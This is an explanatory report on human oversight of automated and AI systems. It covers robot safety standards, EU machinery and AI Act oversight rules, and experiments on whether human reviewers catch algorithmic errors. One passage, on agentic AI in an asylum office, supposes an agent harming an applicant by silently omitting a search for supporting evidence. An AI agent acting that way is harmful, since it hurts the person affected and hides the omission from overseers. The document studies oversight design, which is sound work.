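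In January 2026 the federal government began its own experiment with software in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval before treatment. In six states, private companies now use AI to screen requests for certain services that the government considers prone to waste. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, but the companies earn a share of the money saved when their clinicians refuse.

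## 2016 to 2026: robots that work beside people

Doctors and insurance reviewers can decide whether to act on software's recommendations, but an industrial robot moves without the approval of the workers near it. For decades, factories protected those workers by keeping them out of the robot's reach.

The usual barrier was a fence with an interlocked gate, a simple form of functional safety. Where someone could reach the arm before it stopped, a lock also kept the gate shut until the arm was still.

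A fence also prevents a robot and a worker from sharing a job, such as one where the robot holds a heavy door while the worker fits the wiring. Manufacturers therefore began selling "collaborative" robots for use without a fence. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* put their expected share of industrial robot shipments in 2025 at just under 10 percent. Without a fence, the safety system has to detect the worker or ensure that a collision won't injure her.

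### Keeping a safe distance

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that covers both approaches. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, includes the specification's requirements, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). ISO 10218 has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the companies that install robots. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the second part now explicitly covers a robot's intended use and the objects it handles. An arm that is harmless when carrying a sponge may be dangerous carrying a sheet of steel.

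The first approach, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before anyone can touch it. The shortest permissible distance, given in *Safe physical HRI* (2019), is a sum of six terms:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose that an arm is moving towards a worker at one metre a second. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The worker is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the default speed when the system doesn't measure hers. (The other numbers are invented.)

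| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | Worker's movement until the arm stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Sr | Arm's movement before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Ss | Arm's movement while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | How far she can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects her | Assumed | 0.10 |
| Zd | Uncertainty about her position | Assumed | 0.05 |
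| Zr | Uncertainty about the arm's position | Assumed | 0.01 |
| Sp | Protective distance | Sum | 1.05 |

The worker's movement makes up more than half of the distance. If the arm moved at half the speed with the same brakes, it would stop in 0.15 seconds and the distance would fall to about 0.65 metres. A robot that slows as people approach can therefore keep working when they are closer. But the formula assumes a walking pace, so someone who runs or stumbles towards the arm may reach it before it stops.

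Braking time can matter more than the robot's speed. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a distance of about 0.8 metres for a small arm, the UR3, moving at half a metre a second, because the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 metres for a larger arm, the UR10e, moving at five metres a second. This second figure leaves out C and Zd, which depend on the sensor, and assumes that the arm stops within 50 millimetres in a tenth of a second. An arm braking evenly from five metres a second would travel 250 millimetres in that time, which would raise the distance to about 0.44 metres.

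Factories usually surround a robot with a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the robot when someone crosses them. Systems that track people continuously can let them come closer before the robot has to stop. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), some methods calculate everywhere the person and the robot's arm could reach in the next moment, and let the robot keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away.

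### Making contact harmless

The second approach, power and force limiting, lets a moving robot touch a person if the collision is gentle enough. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how this limits the robot's speed. Each region of the body has a maximum contact force, F, and engineers treat the region as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing the spring until it pushes back with force F takes energy F²/2k. A collision at speed v supplies ½μv², where μ combines the moving mass of the robot with that of the body region (1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

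v = F/√(kμ)

In an invented example, the maximum force on the chest is 200 newtons, the stiffness is 20,000 newtons per metre, and the moving masses are 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 for the person. Then μ is 8 kilograms and the robot may move at up to 0.5 metres a second. If it picks up a load that raises its moving mass to 40 kilograms, the limit falls to about 0.32 metres a second. Engineers must also limit pressure, because a sharp edge concentrates the same force on a smaller area.

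These speeds are slow for a factory, so engineers can combine the two methods. The robot moves fast when nobody is near and slows to a speed at which contact is safe when someone approaches. Neither method relies on the worker or a supervisor noticing the danger and pressing a button.

### Safety systems that learn

Both calculations use values that engineers expect to stay the same after testing, such as the reaction time and the sensor's margin of error. That expectation is harder to justify if the safety system uses machine learning.

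A camera system that has learned from photographs to recognise people can fail to recognise a worker who is crouching behind a pallet. The term Zd can allow for an error of a few centimetres in her position, but not for missing her completely. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by testing the system on many images, though the estimate may not hold in a factory with different lighting, dust or clothing.

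If the system keeps learning after installation, the test results no longer describe the program the factory is running. The system might learn to ignore people in grey overalls, for example, because they have never come close to the arm.

One solution is to keep machine learning out of the safety function. A learned program can choose where the arm goes while a simple, fixed controller checks the arm's speed and distance from people, and stops it if it moves too fast or comes too close. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked similarly. But this solution fails if only a learned system can recognise the person the controller is supposed to protect.

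### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It allows machine learning in safety functions but requires an outside body to assess it first. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories of product always need such an assessment. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers of some other high-risk machines can assess their own products if they follow official EU standards.

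The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". The term most naturally means a system that keeps learning in use. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it should also cover a model trained in the factory and then frozen, because its behaviour is just as hard to predict. Intertek sells tests, and its interpretation isn't law, but it has a point about the camera system, which could overlook a crouching worker even if it never learned anything new. Manufacturers will need an official answer to know which products require an outside assessor.

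Several rules deal with systems that change after testing. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, so a robot may learn a better way to stack boxes but may not stack them outside its assigned area. People must be able to correct the machine at any time, and it must keep data on its software's safety decisions for a year.

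The regulation also relies less on human supervisors than many earlier rules did. Designers must minimize "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", much as Bainbridge would have advised, and emergency stops may only back up other protection.

This approach extends to autonomous mobile machinery, such as a robot that weeds a field by itself. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery manufacturers, explains that such a machine can have a remote supervisor, who receives information and alerts from it and can stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. Physical borders or obstacle detection must also keep the machine within a defined area. These safeguards matter because the machine can send an alert only if it detects the problem. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, did not warn the driver at Williston about the truck it had failed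 to recognise.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's main rules

Some of these machines would also have had to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly. The European Commission's original proposal to simplify the Act left the Machinery Regulation unchanged. In February 2026 the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for sector law to govern AI in machinery (*AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification*, 2026), and lawmakers agreed.

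The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on data, human oversight, quality management and serious-incident reporting. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery-specific standards exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

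EDRi opposed the move in *AI Omnibus deal*. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. If the Commission misses its deadline, the AI Act's requirements won't automatically apply instead.

The change probably affects few products for now. AI in machinery counts as high-risk only if it protects people or could endanger them by failing, and only if the machine belongs to a category that needs outside assessment or would need it if there were no official standards. Few machines meet both conditions, according to the British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). The meaning of "self-evolving" may therefore also determine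 whether some machines have to meet the additional AI requirements.

### Surgical robots

A surgical robot has to touch the patient and often cut her, so neither a protective distance nor a limit on contact force can keep her safe. The main safeguard is the surgeon. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorted 49 robots by how much each one did by itself. The FDA had cleared them, either for the first time or with new capabilities, between 2015 and 2023.

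| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 |
| 3 | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Acts more independently, up to full autonomy | 0 |

The widely used da Vinci system is at level 1, because its instruments move only when the surgeon moves the controls. TSolution One, at level 3, plans how to shape a patient's bone for a new hip or knee and then mills it while the surgeon watches. The surgeon is in the loop when she approves the plan and on the loop during the milling. Because she has approved the plan, she at least knows what the robot should be doing, which Bainbridge's plant operators often did not.

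Researchers disagree about where such robots belong on the scale. *Surgery 4.0* places supervised bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the laser cuts a programmed pattern after the surgeon sets it up. A law that set stricter requirements for level 4 would have to define the levels more precisely.

The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots through a procedure in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lee and colleagues warn that small differences can accumulate over successive comparisons, until a new robot has little in common with the original. Only 19 robots had clinical test data, although these included all three at level 3. The researchers doubt that relying on the surgeon's judgment will be enough for more autonomous robots.

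Manufacturers also advertised machine learning in three robots whose FDA summaries did not mention it. One of them, which transplants hair, supposedly "learns new patterns to deliver continuous improvement". Lee and colleagues did not investigate the discrepancy, so the claims may be only marketing. But if the hair-transplant robot does keep changing, the version that operates on a patient may differ from the one the FDA reviewed.

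### Robots that fall when they stop

A factory arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it stops. A humanoid robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance, so it can fall over if someone cuts the power. An emergency stop could therefore injure the person it was meant to protect. The Machinery Regulation requires that emergency stops work "without creating additional risks" and that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation, but it doesn't specify how a humanoid could meet these requirements.

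A fall changes both of the earlier calculations. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone at least 1.7 metres away as it topples, so the protective distance has to include its height. If it fell like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at about seven metres a second, 14 times the contact speed in the chest example. A designer could make the robot crouch before it cuts the power, but crouching relies on the balance software, which may be what has failed.

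ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to the proposal for the standard, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of robots moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover factories.

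ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*. By June 2026 they had reached the committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment on the text. They hope to publish the standard around May 2028. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

Companies are using two-legged robots without waiting for the standard. In June 2026 the Chinese government began a programme to put humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of the year, with the capacity to deploy on the scale of 10,000 robots, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In August it proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028. By October it had approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids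 perceive their surroundings (Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots*, 2026). In the meantime, companies that use two-legged robots bear the risk of injuries from falls.

ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will not cover household robots, even though they may share a room with small children, who are less able than trained factory workers to get out of the way of a falling machine.

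## 2019 to 2026: human oversight becomes a legal duty

The EU's machinery rules rely mostly on barriers, sensors and automatic stops. For software that helps officials make decisions about people, lawmakers relied more on human oversight, in which people monitor a system and can understand, override and stop it. Human oversight began as voluntary advice.

In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which was human agency and oversight. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that they also included transparency, fairness and accountability. The expert group advised that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A month later the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles that called for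 a "capacity for human determination", which a 2024 revision changed to "human agency and oversight". A passage quoted in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* extends this to misuse and to uses the developer did not intend.

None of this was legally binding. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk.

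### Which systems are high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is such a product itself. In both cases, the law must require an outside body to assess the product. An example might be software that checks whether a lift's doorway is clear before the doors close.

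The other way for a system to count as high-risk is to have a use on the Act's list, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count, such as predicting whether a particular person will reoffend, as COMPAS does, or scoring a person's creditworthiness. A high-risk system is legal if it meets the Act's requirements and no other law forbids it.

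A system's classification depends on the use intended by its provider, the company that develops or sells it. The European Commission looks at sales materials as well as instructions. A company that advertises a general-purpose chatbot to asylum offices can't avoid the rules by excluding that use in its terms of service.

### What a human reviewer changes

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions and meets one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

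| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Highlights word-for-word differences between two statements | Labels the differences as credibility concerns |
| Improves finished human work | Corrects grammar in a completed decision | Adds reasons the official did not give |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Reports inconsistencies in closed cases | Proposes outcomes in live cases |
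| Preparatory task | Transcribes or translates an interview | Advises the official on next steps |

A system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their behaviour or reliability, never qualifies for the exemption. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule them and impose fines. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

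The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a listed use is high-risk, and that a provider can't avoid the category "simply by adding" a requirement for it. A person's role, such as reviewing the output, can only help to show that the software's own task is, for example, procedural or preparatory.

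In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) reads the draft as saying that a system stays in the high-risk category if its human reviewer can't in fact overturn the output. The draft's passage on human involvement is stricter, because the system stays in that category even if the reviewer has full power to overturn the output. If the reviewer lacks that power, the classification is the same, but the system would probably also violate Article 14.

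The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### Article 14, applied to an asylum claim

Suppose that a woman tells border guards she left her home town in March, and later tells an asylum officer that she left in April. Software compares the two statements and marks her file "credibility concern: high". The officer then decides whether to grant her asylum. (The case is invented, but the draft guidelines treat this kind of software as high-risk.)

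Article 14 mainly concerns design. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the asylum office to take, or do both. Whichever it chooses, the people in charge of overseeing the system must be able to do five things.

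They must first be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for faults. The officer might need to know that the developers never tested the software on interviews through an interpreter, who could have mistranslated the month. Someone should also notice if the share of applicants the software flags from one region suddenly doubles.

They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five, since knowing about the bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The provider could do more by showing the officer both statements and asking for her own view before revealing the flag.

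The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. "High" might mean that the software calculated a high probability that the two dates conflict, or that applicants with such conflicts have often been refused. Neither means that this woman is lying. An officer who sees only the label can't tell which meaning is right, so the software probably has to show what triggered the label.

The officer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", or not use the system at all. A program that lets her remove the flag would meet this requirement, at least formally, but one that won't let her close the file until she has confirmed the flag would not.

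Finally, people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement suits a robot arm better than a program that gives advice. The asylum office can easily switch the software off, but the flags it has already produced will stay on applicants' files unless someone removes them.

The provider has to ensure these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors the officer should catch or how much time she should have. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can see whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could spot a mistake. A regulator could test this by adding known errors to the officer's work, but Article 14 doesn't require such a test.

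### Two people for a face match

The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database without their active involvement, usually at a distance. The rule doesn't cover airport gates that only compare a traveller's face with her passport photograph. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

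EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from this requirement where it would be disproportionate. The exemption can cover officials with the power to arrest, detain or deport someone because of a wrong match.

Two reviewers who rely on the same pictures may also make the same mistake, as the people who checked Robert Williams's match in Detroit did. Article 14 requires reviewers to verify a match separately, but it doesn't require them to use different evidence.

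Another provision covers police searches of recorded footage. For a targeted search for a suspect, police need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They don't need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time from verifiable facts linked to the offence, which is roughly what Detroit's police were doing. A match alone can't be the basis for a decision that legally harms someone, but adding a line-up might satisfy that rule, as it might in Maryland.

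### The organisation that uses the software

A well-designed override is useless if the officer isn't allowed to use it, so the Act places separate duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the asylum office. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

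Formal authority is probably not enough, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed. An asylum officer would have little real authority if she had to justify every override in writing but could accept a flag with one click. Article 26 doesn't address this directly. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so an asylum office can decide how many claims each officer handles in a day.

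The asylum office must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the software and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the office has reason to think that using the software as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software on them, so the woman can at least ask whether a flag influenced the decision.

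### Taking part and being effective

Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act depends on whether people can oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires the person to be prepared and able to intervene well, not just to be in a position to intervene.

If the officer reads the whole file and decides the claim herself, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, unless she draws so strongly on the flag that it counts as the decision under the *SCHUFA* ruling. But the software may still violate Article 14 if it gives her no way to understand the flag. Article 14 might allow software to refuse claims by itself while a trained team watches for errors and can reverse them, since it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Article 22 would restrict this, however.

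The two tests overlap, because a person who approves the output without considering it doesn't count as taking part under Article 22. The larger practical difference may be who can enforce them. Article 22 protects the applicant directly and in some cases lets her demand human intervention. Article 14 gives her no such right, so she depends on regulators to check the software. Another part of the Act does entitle her to an explanation of the software's role in certain decisions.

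Both articles are harder to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving every email would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing overall patterns later could miss harm that builds up gradually. The paper proposes that a person decide in advance which rules and values the agent should follow and when it should consult her, then inspect what it did and revise those instructions.

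In the asylum office, an agent might gather records, choose which ones to translate and suggest interview questions. It could harm the applicant by never looking for a document that supports her story, and the officer would see no output to override. A rule set in advance, such as requiring a search for supporting evidence in every case, helps only if someone foresees the problem. The European Commission's draft does close one loophole by treating linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system.

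### The delay and the missing standards

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The case for delay was that companies didn't know in enough detail what to do. The Act required the Commission to publish its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 (European Commission, *Article 6*), but the draft appeared only on 19 May (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

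Technical standards were also late. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards. In October 2025 they released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment and adopted faster procedures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. One of these covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Without it, the provider of the asylum software has to guess whether a warning about automation bias is enough to meet the oversight requirement.

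Opponents of the delay, including digital rights groups, argued that it left people without protection from systems organisations were already using. It also penalised companies that had prepared on time. The woman in the example could go through the whole asylum process before the office had any duty under Article 26 to give its officer the authority to ignore a flag.

The argument from missing standards is strong for providers, who might otherwise have to redesign and retest their software. It is much weaker for deployers, because an asylum office, for example, doesn't need a technical standard to train its staff, give them enough time and let them disagree with the system.

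The Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, with the two new dates as final deadlines. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty. But if the standards are late again, companies can again cite the delay to ask for more time.

Systems already in use when the Act's high-risk rules take effect generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, so an asylum office that installed its software in early 2026 has more than four years to comply. AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as those that hold visa applications and asylum seekers' fingerprints, have until the end of 2030 if they are in place before August 2027.

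### American agencies

The United States has no equivalent law, but the White House has set rules for federal agencies. In March 2024 its Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on AI that affects people's rights or safety. It presumed that software assessing the risks posed by asylum seekers affected their rights. By December 2024, agencies had to test both kinds of AI in realistic conditions, assess their impact, train the people who used them and provide human oversight of significant decisions. For systems that affected rights, they also had to look for discrimination, notify people harmed by a decision, offer human review and, where practicable, let people opt out of the AI. An agency that did not comply had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

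The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025. The new one combines the two categories into "high-impact" AI and gives agencies a year to comply. Although the administration had otherwise set out to remove restrictions on AI, the new memorandum keeps the requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring, training, human oversight and appeals with timely human review. It drops the specific duties to look for discrimination and offer an opt-out.

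As in the Commission's draft, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But both memoranda apply only if the output is a "principal basis" for a significant decision or action, so an asylum agency could argue that a credibility flag was only one factor among many. That argument would probably fail in the EU, where the flag only has to materially influence the decision.

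The American rules took effect sooner than the European ones but are less secure. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, and people harmed by a violation can't sue to enforce the memorandum. A new administration can also replace it without Congress's approval, as one did after little more than a year.

### The Council of Europe convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it that September, but it takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratify it.

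The convention requires governments to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight" suited to the context and risks. They must also provide effective procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights. Unlike Article 14, it doesn't list what an overseer must be able to do, or require that a person be able to override the software. A country could comply through courts, regulators or independent audits.

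The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each country choose how to address risks from other private companies. That flexibility made it easier for countries with very different laws to sign. It also means the treaty will probably change little in the EU, where the AI Act is already more detailed. The treaty could matter more in a country with no AI law, where an asylum seeker might use it to argue that the government owes her a way to challenge the flag.

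The convention does not cover national defence, the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the American memoranda exclude national security systems. None of these rules would therefore require that a commander be able to override software that recommends a target.

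## 2019 to 2026: tests of whether human review works

Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong, and an official then reviews them all. She corrects 40 percent of the errors, leaving 30, but she also overrides 4 percent of the 950 correct decisions, which creates 38 new errors. Giving her the power to override the software, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, has increased the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 68.

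To find her break-even point, let *e* be the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors she corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*w* < *c* × *e*/(1 − *e*)

Here the limit is 0.4 × 0.05/0.95, or about 2.1 percent. At that rate she would correct 20 errors and create 20. To reduce errors overall, more than half of her overrides have to be right, and in the example only 20 of 58 were.

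The limit falls as the software improves. The same official could wrongly override up to 10 percent of correct decisions if the software erred in 20 percent of cases, but only 0.4 percent if it erred in 1 percent. A software upgrade could therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if she works as before.

The calculation counts all errors equally, but some errors often do more harm than others. If each of the software's errors did twice as much harm as each of hers, her review would reduce the total harm from 100 units to 98. An agency can make her errors less harmful relative to the software's by having her review only the refusals, much as California does for health insurance, so that her new mistakes are all wrongful payments.

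The calculation also uses fixed error rates for her, although she will probably catch fewer errors late in the day. It leaves out the errors she might prevent in cases she never sees, for example by noticing that the software misreads one kind of payslip and getting someone to fix it.

### Experiments with risk scores

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) asked several hundred people recruited online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Participants earned more money for accurate predictions, and some also saw a statistical tool's prediction. Those who saw it predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the tool alone. They couldn't judge their own accuracy or the tool's. The tool also pushed their risk estimates up more for Black defendants and down more for white ones.

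A second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), added lending decisions and tried several ways of presenting the score. It judged participants by three standards, quoted in *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022): they should predict more accurately with the tool than without it, know how far to rely on it, and use it without racial or other bias. Participants consistently met only the first standard.

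Seeing a risk score can also change people's priorities. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the summary of a talk on these experiments, reports that participants became more averse to risk. A judge who sees a score may therefore give less weight to a defendant's job or family, and counting wrong predictions wouldn't reveal the change. But the participants weren't judges, and their answers didn't determine whether anyone went to jail.

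*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested officials as well as members of the public. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The 605 people in the first experiment followed the prediction about as often when it came from an algorithm as when it came from a human expert. They may still have trusted it too much, whichever source it came from.

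The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. A reviewer who does this adds bias to decisions even when the tool is unbiased, as some Kentucky judges may have done when they overrode recommendations to release Black defendants.

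The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials may become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

### Call screeners who resisted faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a rare test of officials doing their real job. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records, that estimates how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the software labels the case mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

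For some time the system misread parts of families' records as zero and displayed wrong scores, although most were close to the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool.

Screeners often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. The county then provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores should have been higher, but only 15 percent of the other families investigated, which suggests that the screeners had chosen well.

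Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They still investigated 57 percent of the calls that were labelled mandatory only because of the fault, compared with 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory.

Screeners could see the correct records and hear the caller, and they had made these decisions for years without a score. A screener who opens a file and finds three earlier investigations has good reason to doubt a low score. The detective who arrested Robert Williams in Detroit had no comparable evidence for judging the face match.

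The study therefore gives good evidence that people can catch errors when software has the wrong facts. It gives less evidence about whether they can catch predictions that turn out wrong even with the right facts, because a screener then has nothing to check them against. De-Arteaga and colleagues also wonder whether staff who start after the tool is introduced will do as well, since they won't have learned to work without it.

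### Comparing people with AI, and AI alone

A person working with AI can do better than a person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers newer experiments with generative AI.

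Both analyses report results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive figure in the table means people working with AI did better than the comparison.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Number of results | 370 | 1,955 |
| Compared with the better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
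| Number of results | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about two-thirds of the time. An agency could therefore truthfully report that its officials decide better with the software, even if their review leaves more errors than the software would have made alone. The comparison with the software alone matters when the agency could let it decide without review. If the law or public opinion rules that out, the gain over unaided officials matters more.

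In one set of experiments in the 2024 analysis, people did two tasks with help from AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with AI, which made them less accurate than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with AI.

The wider data show the same pattern. People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The pattern is a problem for oversight, since agencies often buy software because they think it will outperform their staff.

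In these results, when the AI was stronger, people using it fell further behind the AI itself but gained more over people working without it. Better AI can improve the final decisions even while the reviewer wastes part of the improvement. *Humanwashing* is therefore wrong to infer from them that better models may lead to worse outcomes.

The 2024 analysis found a loss when people chose between fixed options, and a small gain, possibly due to chance, when they created something such as text or an image. Most decisions about life and liberty are choices between options, such as whether to detain or release someone. But many of the experiments used online workers or students, who lack a judge's or doctor's experience.

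The 2026 analysis is less certain than its size suggests. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only a small share of the results could show whether the combination beat the AI. Still, its conclusion is much the same as that of the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different experiments.

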